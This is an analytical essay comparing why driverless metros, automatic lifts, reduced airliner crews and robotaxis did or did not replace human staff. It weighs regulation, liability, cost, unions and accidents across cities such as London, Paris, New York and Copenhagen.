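The IEC's method is to start with a hazard, identify its causes and what triggers an accident, and then list safeguards. Suppose the hazard is a train hitting a person on the track. The person may have fallen from a platform, climbed down on purpose or walked away from a halted train, and the trigger is an approaching train. The operator can keep people off the track with a barrier, or detect them and stop the train.

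*Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), the British rail regulator's guidance for trains without staff, lets an operator either fit platform barriers and check that nothing is caught between them and the train, or leave the platform open and detect obstacles along the whole gap and on the track ahead. If a detector goes off while a train is leaving, the train must brake, and no other train may enter the platform until a competent person has identified the cause and reset the system. If a passenger forces a door open between stations, the train must stop, the power must shut off and the controllers must get a warning.

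The operator then has to prove to the regulator that the safeguard performs at least as well as the person it replaces, which is hard to show for rare events. TfL and the Mayor of London reported that two people had fallen from platform 13 at Stratford in seven years, including Brian Mitchell, who died there in 2023. At that rate, engineers would wait decades for enough real falls at one platform to judge a detector.

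TfL is therefore testing detection in stages. In December 2025 it began a trial at three Central line stations of software that analyses images from the existing cameras. Engineers are first finding and correcting false alerts, and staff will respond to alerts only once TfL trusts the system. The Londoner's *Brian Mitchell was hit by four tubes before anyone intervened* reports that in an earlier trial at Willesden Green station, staff considered only 1 percent of alerts invalid. That is encouraging, but it does not count the falls the software missed, which matter more for safety.

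There is no good figure for drivers' performance either, so a detector has to match a human performance that TfL has not measured. After Mitchell's death, TfL retrained its 3,500 train operators, but it told the coroner that falls were too infrequent to quantify the retraining's effect in absolute terms.

### What five countries require

In France, Article 3 of the Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) requires a new or altered system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, or as comparable systems elsewhere. The comparison must take account of newer good practice, so a new line cannot simply match the safety of one that opened in 1998. An assessor independent of the builder and the operator checks the safety case.

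*Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the state's technical service for urban railways, gives three ways to make that case. A project can follow accepted standards, compare itself with a system that has a good record, or analyse the risk of each possible accident directly. Although the test is of overall safety, a project may not offset a greater risk of accidents that hurt many people, such as fires and collisions, with a lower risk of accidents to individuals. A driverless line therefore could not justify a worse plan for evacuating a burning train by citing the falls that its platform doors prevent. However, a special operating rule can make up for a weakness in the structure, and posting staff might be one such rule.

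British law requires operators to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Bull wrote in 2021 that Britain required platform doors at the highest grade of automation. The 2024 guidance allows obstacle detection instead. At Turnham Green, two types of train cannot share a set of platform doors, so the new guidance removes one objection to driverless trains there, but only if TfL can find a detector reliable enough for a busy station.

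The Docklands railway has no platform doors, and the regulator has accepted this. After a passenger, Flora Shen, died on the track, a coroner raised concerns in May 2020 about how quickly anyone could stop a train. In its reply, the Office of Rail and Road (2020) agreed with the railway that platform doors would cost too much relative to the number of people who got onto the track. It added that it could not compel an operator to do more than the legal minimum.

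The regulator also told the coroner that no off-the-shelf product could detect people on the track and stop approaching trains. That claim was too broad, or at least needed explaining, because Vancouver had relied on such detectors since the 1980s and Nuremberg since 2008. The difficulty may have been fitting them to an existing railway, and Vancouver's experience shows that they can cause many false alarms.

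According to the Office of Rail and Road, the Docklands railway was designed to be able to run unattended. But if it withdrew its attendants, it would have to meet the guidance for unattended trains, including on protecting or monitoring the platform edge. Its open platforms are acceptable partly because the railway is old and partly because it has kept its staff.

Schnieder (2018) explains in *Hochautomatisierte Systeme im Nahverkehr und ihre Inbetriebnahme* that German rules require a train without a driver to start only with its doors closed and to brake by itself if it derails. Passengers must be able to speak to a staffed control point, and stations need emergency stop switches or other protection against moving trains. The operator must also be able to rescue passengers promptly from a stranded train.

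Before approving a driverless line, the supervisory authority checks the plans and fixes the technical rules so that they do not change halfway through a long project. Engineers then compare the installed equipment with the plans and run single trains at night, then several at once. They may also run a full trial service without passengers, as they did on Nuremberg's U2 in 2009 before the government of Middle Franconia approved driverless trains there. Schnieder notes that procedures differ between European countries and even within Germany, so Nuremberg's approval would not automatically count elsewhere.

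In the United States, federal law requires every state with a metro to have an oversight agency independent of the operator. The operator writes a safety plan, and the agency approves it, audits the railway and can order corrections. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission fills this role for the capital's metro. The federal oversight rules do not set the number of staff on a metro train, and Honolulu opened a line with unattended trains in 2023.

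India's earlier rules required an employee on board, whereas most of the other rules compared here specify a result or a function.

| Rules | What the operator must show | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62267 | Suitable safeguards for the driver's functions | Left to local authorities |
| France, 2017 decree | Overall safety at least equal to existing or comparable systems | Not mentioned in Article 3 |
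| Britain, 2024 guidance | Results at least as good as with a driver | Not required if other means achieve this |
| Germany | Specific functions for trains without drivers | Not required |
| United States, federal oversight rules | A safety plan that the state agency approves | No number set |
| India, earlier rules | Compliance with a set procedure for driverless trains | Required |
| India, 2020 rules | Clearance from the safety commissioner | Required when certain equipment fails |

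### Who pays and who can be prosecuted

A passenger injured on a driverless train would normally claim against the operator. The same is true when a driver makes a mistake, because English law, like many other systems, generally makes employers pay for their employees' negligence at work. Removing drivers therefore does not shift the cost of claims from them to the operator, but it does change the evidence needed. The passenger may have to show that the company designed, maintained or supervised the railway badly, which is harder to investigate than whether a driver was looking ahead.

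The operator may in turn claim against its supplier under their contract, and injured passengers can sometimes sue a manufacturer directly. After the Fort Totten collision of 2009, victims and their families sued both the Washington metro and companies involved in its train control equipment. Dividing responsibility in such cases can be difficult. At Yokohama, for example, neither the railway nor the manufacturer had clearly taken charge of fitting the systems together.

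Both companies and individuals can be prosecuted under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act. A company commits an offence if it does not protect the public so far as is reasonably practicable, and it must prove in court that it could not reasonably have done more. Directors can be guilty too if the offence results from their consent or neglect. Every employee must take reasonable care at work, whether in a cab or a control centre.

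A company can be prosecuted even when a driver was aboard. Seven passengers died when a tram overturned in Croydon, south London, in 2016. Prosecutors charged the driver, TfL and the company that ran the trams. In 2023 a jury acquitted the driver, while the two organisations, which had pleaded guilty, were fined £10 million and £4 million. Managers are harder to convict. Japanese courts acquitted four former presidents of the railway responsible for the 2005 Amagasaki derailment, in which the driver died.

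### The inquests into two London deaths

The deaths of Flora Shen and Brian Mitchell led to coroners' investigations, a different kind of legal scrutiny. An English coroner investigates how a person died but may not decide who is liable. A coroner who believes that others could die in the same way must report the risk to whoever can act on it. The recipient has 56 days to reply, but the coroner cannot order any action.

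In Shen's case, the coroner was concerned that stopping a train might depend on a passenger seeing the danger and reaching the attendant in time. Transport for London (2020) replied that an attendant near a control panel could apply the emergency brake within one to five seconds, and that controllers could also stop trains. But pressing the passenger alarm on a moving train does not stop it directly. The regulator defended this, arguing that passengers on main-line trains misuse such controls and that people may climb out of a train that stops between stations.

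The railway had more than 1,000 cameras at its 45 stations, and one control-centre employee was assigned to watch the screens. Transport for London acknowledged that nobody could watch every camera at once and that the railway often relied on passengers to report hazards. It promised clearer signs for the platform alarms and further work on detection. It did not propose more attendants, who in any case spend most of their time inside the train and cannot see the track ahead.

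Mitchell's death raised the question of what a driver in the cab should have seen. In *Brian Mitchell*, the coroner, Irvine (2025), recorded evidence that an attentive driver could have stopped many metres short of him. TfL replied that the accident investigators had not reached that conclusion, and that the law bound the inquest to their findings on the causes.

RAIB's *Fatal accident at Stratford London Underground station* (2025) found that a colleague standing on the platform may have distracted the first driver, in addition to any effect of automatic driving. The third driver saw something but did not recognise it as a person. The Londoner reports that this driver mistook Mitchell for an inflatable doll, partly because the driver believed any emergency would already have stopped the trains.

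When TfL was asked at the inquest about training for such lapses of attention, it cited guidance that suggested humming or twanging a rubber band. The coroner recorded an accidental death and sent his concerns to TfL, the mayor and the transport secretary rather than to the drivers.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that after an accident, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the automated system. This can happen to people in the position of the Stratford drivers. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

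The reaction to Stratford partly fits this. In a reply to the coroner published by the Department for Transport (2026), the rail minister called three drivers' failure to notice Mitchell "extremely serious". The drivers had real control, since any of them could have braked, but their job made it hard to stay alert enough to use it. RAIB took account of this difficulty and addressed both its recommendations, including one on detection technology, to London Underground.

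Elsewhere, officials have not always blamed the nearest person. After the Joo Koon collision in Singapore, the minister explained that the driver could not have known about the software failure, which the supplier had to correct. In Kuala Lumpur, official investigators blamed human error, but the employee had been driving the train by hand in the wrong direction, so he had far more direct control than Elish's idea assumes. Poor procedures may also have contributed.

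When a train has no driver, the risk of unfair blame can move to the control centre. Before a train restarts after an obstacle alarm, a persistent door fault or an unauthorised door opening, the British guidance requires an authorised person to record the suspected cause, how staff resolved the problem, and that the train can safely continue. This discourages careless restarts, but it also links a controller to a decision about a train that he or she may be able to see only on a screen. If a camera does not show the danger, investigators would also need to examine the equipment and how many trains the controller was handling.

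### Whether liability keeps staff on trains

Fear of liability may have delayed driverless trains in Paris, since it was one of the issues that stalled the RATP's early debate. But the company later opened line 14 and converted two older lines to driverless operation, so any such delay was temporary.

The reasons operators have published for keeping staff mostly do not concern liability. TfL cited cost, Delhi's metro wanted to give passengers confidence, and Singapore's operators wanted to recover from faults faster. Insurers or lawyers may have influenced some of these decisions privately, but the public explanations do not mention them. Keeping a driver would also give an operator little legal protection, because the operator usually pays for the driver's mistakes and can be prosecuted alongside the driver.

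Liability could eventually help to remove drivers. After Mitchell's death, TfL came under pressure to detect people on the track automatically, which unattended trains also need to do at open platforms. But TfL is testing the detection equipment as an aid to staff and has no plans for driverless Underground trains.

Safety approval has had a clearer effect on staffing. In 1987, British inspectors required a person on the train or the platform before the Docklands railway could open, and its attendants are still there. The railway can keep its platforms without doors because doors would cost too much for the risk they would remove. To withdraw its attendants, it would have to pay for any equipment needed and prove that the new arrangement was at least as safe, which an operator that keeps its staff does not have to do.

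## Costs, jobs and strikes: which explanation fits the cities

An operator that keeps its staff also gives up any savings on wages. How much it would save depends heavily on staff who don't work on trains.

### What unattended lines save

In *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (2015), Cohen, Barron and colleagues at Imperial College London concluded that unattended operation could reduce staff numbers by 30 to 70 percent. They worked with two groups of metro operators that compare their performance, and used questionnaires and interviews to collect figures for 23 lines.

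The range is so wide partly because operators staff their stations differently. The Imperial group divided the number of operating staff by the number of trains and stations in service, according to *Research*, a Community of Metros page about the group's studies. By this measure, lines with staff in stations but not on trains had 30 percent fewer staff than fully staffed lines, according to a press summary reposted on the forum SkyriseCities. The 70 percent figure seems to describe lines that had no staff in stations either. If so, more than half of the largest saving came from removing station staff, which an operator could do while keeping its drivers.

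Cutting staff reduces the wage bill by a smaller proportion if the remaining staff earn more. If a line employs 30 percent fewer people and pays each of them 20 percent more, its wage bill falls by only 16 percent. Cohen and colleagues noted that pay on unattended lines affected the saving. Seven metros reported that such lines cost more to build, and two estimated an annual return of 10 to 15 percent on the investment. The operators supplied these figures, and two estimates are too few to generalise from.

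Some of the gain comes from running trains faster. Railway Gazette reports that the average speed on line 1 in Paris rose from 24.4 to 30 km/h after automation. At the higher speed, the line needs nearly a fifth fewer trains in motion to provide the same frequency. But the RATP also replaced the trains and signalling and added platform doors in the same project, so removing the driver cannot account for all of the gain.

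The evidence has improved little since 2015. Europe's Rail's *D38.9 Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026), from research on automating main-line railways, estimates staff productivity from a few scenarios. It warns that remote driving can require additional staff, which would cancel some of the benefit.

### Jobs removed and people moved

Copenhagen has the most detailed published forecast of how driverless operation would affect each group of staff. Ramboll's *Reorganisation of the S-bane for Driverless Operation* (2017), a consultants' study for the Danish transport ministry, compared the suburban railway's 2016 staffing with the staffing it would need without drivers.

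| Staff group | With drivers | Without drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 526 | 0 |
| Ticket inspectors, who would become train stewards | 123 | 180 |
| Supervisors and coordinators | 31 | 23 |
| Staff who move trains in depots | 63 | 16 |
| Maintenance staff | 211 | 211 |
| Total | 954 | 430 |

The plan would abolish 589 jobs and create 65, or about one new job for every nine lost. The number of non-maintenance staff would fall by 71 percent. The study's summary gives a 90 percent cut in operating staff, but the study's table does not support that figure once the stewards are counted.

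Staff reductions would save the railway DKK 3.36 billion over 30 years, discounted to 2016 values. Maintaining the new detectors, fences and other infrastructure would cost DKK 672 million, a fifth of that saving.

Yet Ramboll thought the railway might not have to dismiss anybody. Ramboll expected 206 drivers to retire or resign between 2024 and 2029, but the railway would have to replace those who left before the first driverless trains arrived, so 339 drivers would still be surplus. The state railway, DSB, also employs about 1,000 drivers on regional and long-distance trains, and drivers leaving those services would open about 310 posts during the four years of surplus. That would leave roughly 30 people to place elsewhere. Each driver who transferred would need six and a half months of training.

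So an operator can keep a promise of no dismissals and still remove more than half of the jobs. A passenger might mainly notice that there were more stewards.

The remaining jobs on automated lines also change. Ramon Malla, who ran Barcelona's automated lines, told RailStaff that operating staff there take on some maintenance and learn more about the whole system. Malla also chaired a UITP group that promotes such lines, but the staffing of line 14 in Paris fits his description. The later Imperial research, as reported by Community of Metros, found that unattended lines are generally more reliable but that incidents on them can be harder to manage.

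### What happens in a strike

Paris provided a good test in December 2019, when every union at the RATP called an indefinite strike over plans to raise the retirement age. For the first day, 5 December, the company concentrated its available staff on two regional lines and five metro lines. RATP's *Mouvement social* (2019) lists the metro lines as 1, 4, 7, 9 and 14. Only lines 1 and 14 were driverless.

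A week later, RATP forecast normal service all day on lines 1 and 14, but only partial service at peak times on lines 4, 7 and 9. On Sunday 29 December, lines 1 and 14 ran normally while 12 other lines, including 4, 7 and 9, stayed shut all day (The Local, 2019). Management had given all five lines priority, so its choice of where to send staff does not explain the difference.

London's Docklands Light Railway has no drivers, but its trains may not run without an attendant, according to HuffPost UK's *DLR Strike*. When the RMT union called a 48-hour strike in November 2015, Transport for London's *Update on DLR services affected by RMT strike action* (2015) announced that there was no service. On the second day, Transport for London's *Advice for customers during DLR strike* (2015) reported a few trains between Canning Town and Prince Regent, with the last at about 7:10 pm.

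During another strike in March 2018, the operator kept two sections open, but they were expected to close at four in the afternoon because there were too few staff, according to Transport for London's *Advice to DLR passengers during 48hr strike* (2018). RMT (2023) called a strike over pay in November 2023, which was expected to halt all services, according to The Railway Hub's *Passengers warned of disruption on Docklands Light Railway due to strike*.

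The number of people who must come to work probably explains much of the contrast. In 2008, line 14 had about 45 supervisors, with three in the control centre at a time. Covering three shifts would take nine people, or one supervisor in five, although the line also needs staff to reach broken-down trains. The Docklands railway needs more than 50 attendants at once to run its full peak service, so if only one in five comes to work, it can run about a fifth of its trains.

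But the two strikes are hard to compare. The 2015 Docklands strike involved staff of all grades, and RMT London Calling's *In the news* lists changes to the control centre among the causes. A walkout by controllers could also stop an unattended line. In Paris, nobody has published how many supervisors on lines 1 and 14 joined the 2019 strike, so it is unclear whether those lines ran because they needed few people or because their supervisors were less willing to strike.

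Strikers can also adapt. On 23 December 2019, a few dozen activists near the Gare de Lyon stopped passengers from boarding one of the few metro lines still running, probably line 1 or line 14, which both stop there, according to Associated Press' *Protesters block Paris subway on 19th day of pension strikes* (2019). Removing drivers makes a general strike much less disruptive but does not end strikes.

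### Five explanations and a dozen cities

The table compares the cities on five possible explanations for keeping or removing staff: capital cost, union power, regulation, accidents, and whether the line was new. London has two rows because its two systems developed differently. A dash means there is no clear evidence of an effect.

| City | Staff on trains | Capital cost | Unions | Regulation | Accidents | Line |
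|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | Normally none | Part of a new line | No metro drivers to displace | Allowed open platforms with detectors | – | New |
| Lyon, line D | None since 1992 | Part of a new line | Shared pay scale probably helped | – | – | New |
| Paris, lines 1 and 4 | None since 2012 and 2023 | Regional authority paid for line 4 | Strong, but signed agreements on line 1 | Allowed it | – | Old |
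| Nuremberg, U2 | No drivers since 2010 | Mostly subsidised | Drivers retrained | Approved after staged tests | – | Old |
| London Underground | Driver | Billions of pounds | Opposed, but never tested | Required platform doors until 2024 | – | Old |
| London Docklands | Attendant | Platform doors judged too costly | Attendants can strike | Required a person in 1987 | – | New |
| New York | Driver and conductor | Probably small | Contract blocks change | – | – | Old |
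| Toronto, Line 1 | Driver alone since 2022 | Signals already renewed | No job losses promised | – | – | Old |
| Delhi, Magenta line | None since 2025 | Part of a new line | – | Commissioner had to approve | – | New |
| Singapore, North East line | Attendant | Part of a new line | – | Supported staff but did not require them | – | New |
| Osaka | None since 2000 | Part of a new line | – | – | Attendants for six years | New |
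| Yokohama | None | Part of a new line | – | – | Staff for three months | New |
| Copenhagen, S-train | Driver, with removal planned | Low because renewal is due | Transfers and retirements planned | Mixed running needs approval | – | Old |

New lines are cheaper to equip for automation than old ones, but a line's age does not determine whether it carries staff. The Docklands railway and Singapore's North East line were built new and still carry attendants, while Paris and Nuremberg removed drivers from old lines. Malla told RailStaff that cities never go back to building conventional lines after building an automated one. London is an exception, because it opened the Elizabeth line with drivers 35 years after the Docklands railway.

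A union's power to stop trains is a poor predictor of whether staff stay on them. Drivers in Paris had that power and still lost their posts on two lines. Transit workers in New York may not legally strike, but their contract has kept two-person crews. This suggests that a legal veto protects jobs better than the threat of a strike, though New York is the only city that supports that conclusion.

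Regulators had a clear effect on the Docklands railway and in Delhi. On the Underground, regulation mattered less than cost. The more flexible British guidance came out on 8 July 2024 (Office of Rail and Road, *Draft principles for the operation of unattended passenger trains*, 2024), but London's mayor ended work on driverless trains later that year.

Accidents explain the least, since no city in the table has kept staff permanently because of one.

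A sixth explanation, capacity, fits some decisions better than any of the five listed above. Nuremberg automated U2, where it needed more capacity, and kept drivers on U1, where it did not. Stéphane Maillet of Île-de-France Mobilités, the Paris region's transport authority, says in RATP Dev's *Libérer tout le potentiel du métro automatique* that capacity and the complexity of operating a line matter most in the choice. London got similar capacity from new signals while keeping its drivers, so it had one less reason to remove them.

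Thirteen cases are too few to separate the explanations statistically, because five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways and the factors tend to occur together. A new line usually has cheap installation, modern safety equipment and no drivers to displace, so if it runs without staff, any of the three could be the reason. The table also omits cities that considered driverless trains and dropped the idea, which might show more clearly what stops a project.

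### London and New York

London and New York both kept their staff, but the cost estimates favored doing so only in London. Driverless trains there would have a capital cost of over £7 billion and recover only a fifth of it, according to the city's 2020 business case. New York could save an estimated $221 million a year by halving its number of conductors, without needing platform doors or wider tunnels.

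New York would mainly need cameras or mirrors, and training for operators. Armlovich thinks these would cost little, partly because of Chicago's experience, but he gives no dollar figure. The Effective Transit Alliance cites the cameras and screens from the L line's 2005 trial, but these are more than 20 years old and might need replacing.

Nobody has published the cost of equipping the whole subway. At $221 million a year, the MTA would save $4.4 billion in 20 years, ignoring inflation and interest. The subway has 472 stations, so the equipment would pay for itself within 20 years unless it cost more than $9 million a station. Cameras and screens should cost far less. Higher pay for operators working alone would reduce the saving, but New York's position would resemble London's only if the raises took up most of it.

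Before Chicago's transit authority removed conductors in 1997, it expected a net saving of $13.8 million, about 9 percent of what it spent on running trains. Armlovich reports that the cost of running a train for an hour then fell 23 percent within a year. This is much more than the authority had forecast, so other changes probably contributed.

Toronto is a closer comparison. Its transit commission, the TTC, moved Line 1 from two-person crews to a single operator. According to TTC's *One-Person Train Operation on Line 1*, the change began on one section in August 2021, on Sundays only, became daily in November, and covered the whole line a year later. TTC's *Message from the Executives* adds that the change was complete less than two months after automatic train control was working along the entire line. New York's L has had comparable signals for about two decades and still has two-person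 crews.

In a statement copied to the forum UrbanToronto, the TTC put the savings from one-person operation on Lines 1 and 4 at about $18 million Canadian and promised to achieve them through attrition, without job losses. The City of Toronto's 2022 budget shows 99 fewer positions, but that figure combines one-person operation with several other measures, so the number of crew jobs removed is unclear.

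Cost can therefore explain London but not New York. The contract explains why the MTA could not act alone, but management was also reluctant to fight over it. In a report quoted by Streetsblog NYC in 2022, the MTA defended two-person crews by citing the length of its trains and the wishes of passengers and elected officials. The Transport Workers Union says a poll it commissioned found overwhelming public support for conductors. A union-commissioned poll is weak evidence of what passengers would choose if they knew the cost, but it can influence politicians.

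The two cities also kept different crew members. New York has kept a second crew member, a job London had abolished on every line by 2000. London has kept its last crew member, whom no operator can remove just by installing cameras. A fair test of the cost explanation would compare the same step in both cities. London took the cheap step of removing the second crew member but not the expensive step of removing the last, as the cost explanation predicts, while New York has not taken even the cheap step.

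### Replacing trains and signals

Ramboll's study of Copenhagen shows why timing matters. It counted only the extra cost of choosing driverless trains over new ones with drivers, because the current trains reach the end of their lives between 2026 and 2036 and the railway was already installing signals that could later support unattended operation.

| Extra cost or saving, without more trains running | Value over 30 years, DKK million |
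|---|---|
| Signalling upgrade | 47 |
| Driverless equipment on trains | 184 |
| Detection at platform edges | 671 |
| Fences along the track | 329 |
| Savings from needing fewer trains | −201 |
| Staff reductions | −3,363 |

Signals and trains, often the obstacle on an old line, account for only DKK 231 million of the extra cost. After the other expenses, including maintenance and administration, the project would have a net gain of DKK 1.3 billion and pay for itself in 18 years. Its annual return would be about 6 percent, or over 9 percent if the railway also ran 24 percent more service. Both returns are below the 10 to 15 percent that two metros reported to the Imperial researchers.

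A city that doesn't convert to driverless operation when it renews its trains or signals may wait decades for another chance. Ramboll advised Denmark to decide on driverless operation before ordering new trains, to avoid altering them after delivery. London's new Piccadilly trains and Nuremberg's new U1 trains are designed for later conversion, at some extra cost. Renewal makes it cheaper to remove crews but doesn't ensure that cities do so. New York's L and 7 lines have kept their crews despite new signals.

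Retirements can make it easier to agree on removing train staff. Armlovich calculated that 2,157 of the operators and conductors employed in New York in 2019 would have at least 25 years' service by the end of 2024. That is more than the 1,582 conductors' jobs he proposed to cut, so his hope of avoiding layoffs is plausible. The opportunity returns as each generation of staff nears retirement, but it may not coincide with the replacement of trains and signals.

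Eurailpress' *Hitachi soll Automatisierungssysteme für S-Bahn Kopenhagen liefern* reports that DSB has ordered the station systems for fully automatic operation in Copenhagen. The savings and transfers are still forecasts. Ramboll put the chance of serious resistance from drivers and unions at 35 to 60 percent, but it was more worried that drivers would leave too soon. DSB would need many of them until the last years of the changeover, even though it had already announced that it would abolish their jobs.

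## Lifts, airliner cockpits and robotaxis, 1945 to 2026

Lifts, airliners and robotaxis (self-driving taxis) can provide a check on the five explanations drawn from metros. Almost all lifts now run without operators. Airliners no longer carry a flight engineer but still have two pilots. Robotaxis began carrying passengers without a safety driver only in the last few years.

### The lift operators of New York

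A lift operator worked the doors, controlled the car with a lever and stopped it level with the floor. Push-button lifts that passengers could operate themselves had existed since the 1890s, mostly in small apartment buildings. In a busy office tower, somebody also had to decide which car should answer which call, and until about 1950 this usually required operators and a dispatcher in the lobby.

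In the common story, a strike in September 1945 ended the job of lift operator. In Gizmodo's version, manufacturers had already built a driverless lift, but people were afraid of it. "People walked in and looked and walked right back out," said Lee Gray, who has studied the history of lifts. Then New York's operators went on strike, which kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. *The Strike That Automated Passenger Lifts*, a trade blog article, puts the number of strikers at 15,000 and says manufacturers responded with automatic lifts that had an emergency stop button, a telephone and a recorded voice. Some versions add advertisements in which children and grandmothers pressed the buttons.

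The strike was large. The chronology in *Working Class New York* (Freeman, 2021), a history of the city's labour movement, records that it tied up Manhattan. *Lift Workers' Strike* (Timaru Herald, 1945) reported on the fifth day that thousands of workers were still idle and that both sides had agreed to arbitration.

But two earlier liftmen's strikes in New York had not ended the job. In March 1936, the Otago Daily Times reported that more than 10,000 strikers were returning to 2,500 buildings after a fortnight. Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943) describes thousands of office workers climbing the stairs at Radio City, a group of 12 buildings where 27,000 people worked.

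The employment figures don't fit the story well either. In a 1963 news report reposted by Realtime1960s, union president Thomas Shortman said New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. The 1950 figure, from five years after the strike, is more than twice the number of operators who had walked out. Employment then fell by an average of about 9 percent a year until 1963.

Two other changes fit the timing better than the strike does. Around 1950, manufacturers began selling controls that could dispatch a whole bank of lifts in a busy tower. Manhattan was also building offices again after the Depression and the war, and a new tower, like a new metro line, had no operators to displace. The strike may still have persuaded some owners to order automatic lifts that took years to arrive, so the dates do not rule it out as a cause. Comparing orders for automatic lifts before and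 after 1945 would test its effect better than looking at the strike's size.

The history of lifts therefore supports the finding from Paris that workers' power to stop a service does not protect their jobs. It also fits the explanation that automation is easier in new construction. It weakens the argument that staff must stay until passengers feel safe, because most of New York's operators had already gone by 1963, when some women still refused to board an empty lift and waited until about half a dozen people were inside. Some newer buildings installed television cameras.

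### How airliners lost the flight engineer

An airliner in flight cannot stop and wait for help as a lift or a metro train can, so a crew must be able to deal with a fault and land.

Large airliners of the 1950s and 1960s usually carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure from a separate panel. Until 1965, American rules required an engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. The regulator then replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload.

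Boeing designed its 737, which entered service in 1968, for two pilots. At United and a few other American airlines, agreements with the pilots' union kept a third crew member in the cockpit for more than a decade. The union contract on New York's subway has similarly preserved the conductor's job.

In 1981 the union threatened a nationwide stoppage over crew size on the next generation of aircraft, and President Reagan appointed a task force whose verdict the union agreed to accept. The task force found that two pilots could fly the new airliners safely, and Boeing delivered its 767 with a two-person cockpit. Airlines mostly kept flight engineers on older aircraft until they retired the planes, so the job disappeared over decades.

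This supports two of the metro explanations. A contract can keep a crew member on after the machine can run without one, and crew members are usually removed when new equipment is introduced. But it also suggests that a contract is a less permanent barrier than New York's experience implies. The union gave way after a body it had agreed to trust ruled on safety, whereas the arbitrator in New York's L line case did not rule on safety.

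### One pilot awake

The next proposal would let one of the two remaining pilots fly the aircraft alone during cruise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied this arrangement, called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aeromedical Concerns With Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that the other pilot would sleep for part of this time, and that both would be at the controls for the critical phases of the flight.

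Airlines now put a third or fourth pilot on the longest flights so that the crew can take turns resting. The proposal would save the cost of the extra pilots and still keep two on board. But a sleeping pilot cannot intervene until he or she has woken up, reached the seat and understood the situation.

EASA's research examined this gap. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) covers how long grogginess lasts after waking, and fatigue and boredom in the pilot who stays awake. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on simulator tests of crews' workload, awareness and decisions, both in normal flight and when equipment failed.

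The test was whether one pilot in cruise would be at least as safe as two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the conclusion that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This means that nobody has yet shown one pilot to be as safe as two, which is a narrower claim than that flying with one pilot is dangerous. A different cockpit might change the answer. EASA's *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* presents its findings as material for the agency's rulemaking, which remains open.

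Pilots' unions campaigned throughout against leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. The European Cockpit Association told FLYER magazine that the finding could not be clearer. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told the assembly of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that the dangers were the lone pilot's workload, errors that nobody catches, fatigue, security and the pilot falling ill.

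AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reports that EASA paused its work after strong union opposition. The pause did follow the opposition, but that is weak evidence that the opposition caused it. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 in January 2025, months before the final report. AIN adds that the agency had by then said cockpits would have to change. The unions had more influence in the case of the flight engineer, through contracts that bound particular airlines.

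In late 2026, large airliners still fly with at least two pilots. Regulation explains this much better than it explains staffing on most metros, because aviation rules set a minimum number of pilots and most metro rules set no minimum for train staff. Cost explains little, since airlines would save money by carrying fewer pilots on long flights but are not allowed to.

### From safety driver to empty car

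A robotaxi usually starts out with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over if the software makes a mistake. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver had been looking away from the road. As at Stratford station in London, the person who could have braked had spent a long time watching a machine that seldom needed help.

In California, a company needs permits from two agencies to remove the safety driver and charge for rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may use the road. It has allowed testing with a driver since 2014 and without one since 2018. Under the rules described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before it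 can apply for commercial deployment. The earlier rules did not set these mileage requirements. The company must also present a structured safety case.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers. It runs four programmes and calls a car with a safety driver "drivered" (Inside Global Tech, *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits*, 2022). The last column below comes from the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, as of August 2026.

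| Programme | Safety driver | Fares | Companies listed without a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No | Aurora, AutoX, Ghost Autonomy, Motional, Waymo, Zoox |
| Driverless Pilot | No | No | Waymo, Zoox |
| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes | Waymo |
| Driverless Deployment | No | Yes | Waymo |

Few self-driving car companies progress from testing with a driver to charging fares for driverless rides. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six that have received permits to test without one. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had the only driverless taxi service that could charge fares.

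Robotaxis strongly support the explanation based on newness. Waymo had no taxi drivers of its own to replace, and the drivers who lose fares to it work for other companies or for themselves, so they cannot stop its cars by striking. Removing the driver also saves much more relative to revenue in a taxi than in a metro, because a taxi driver carries one or two passengers at a time and a metro driver carries hundreds.

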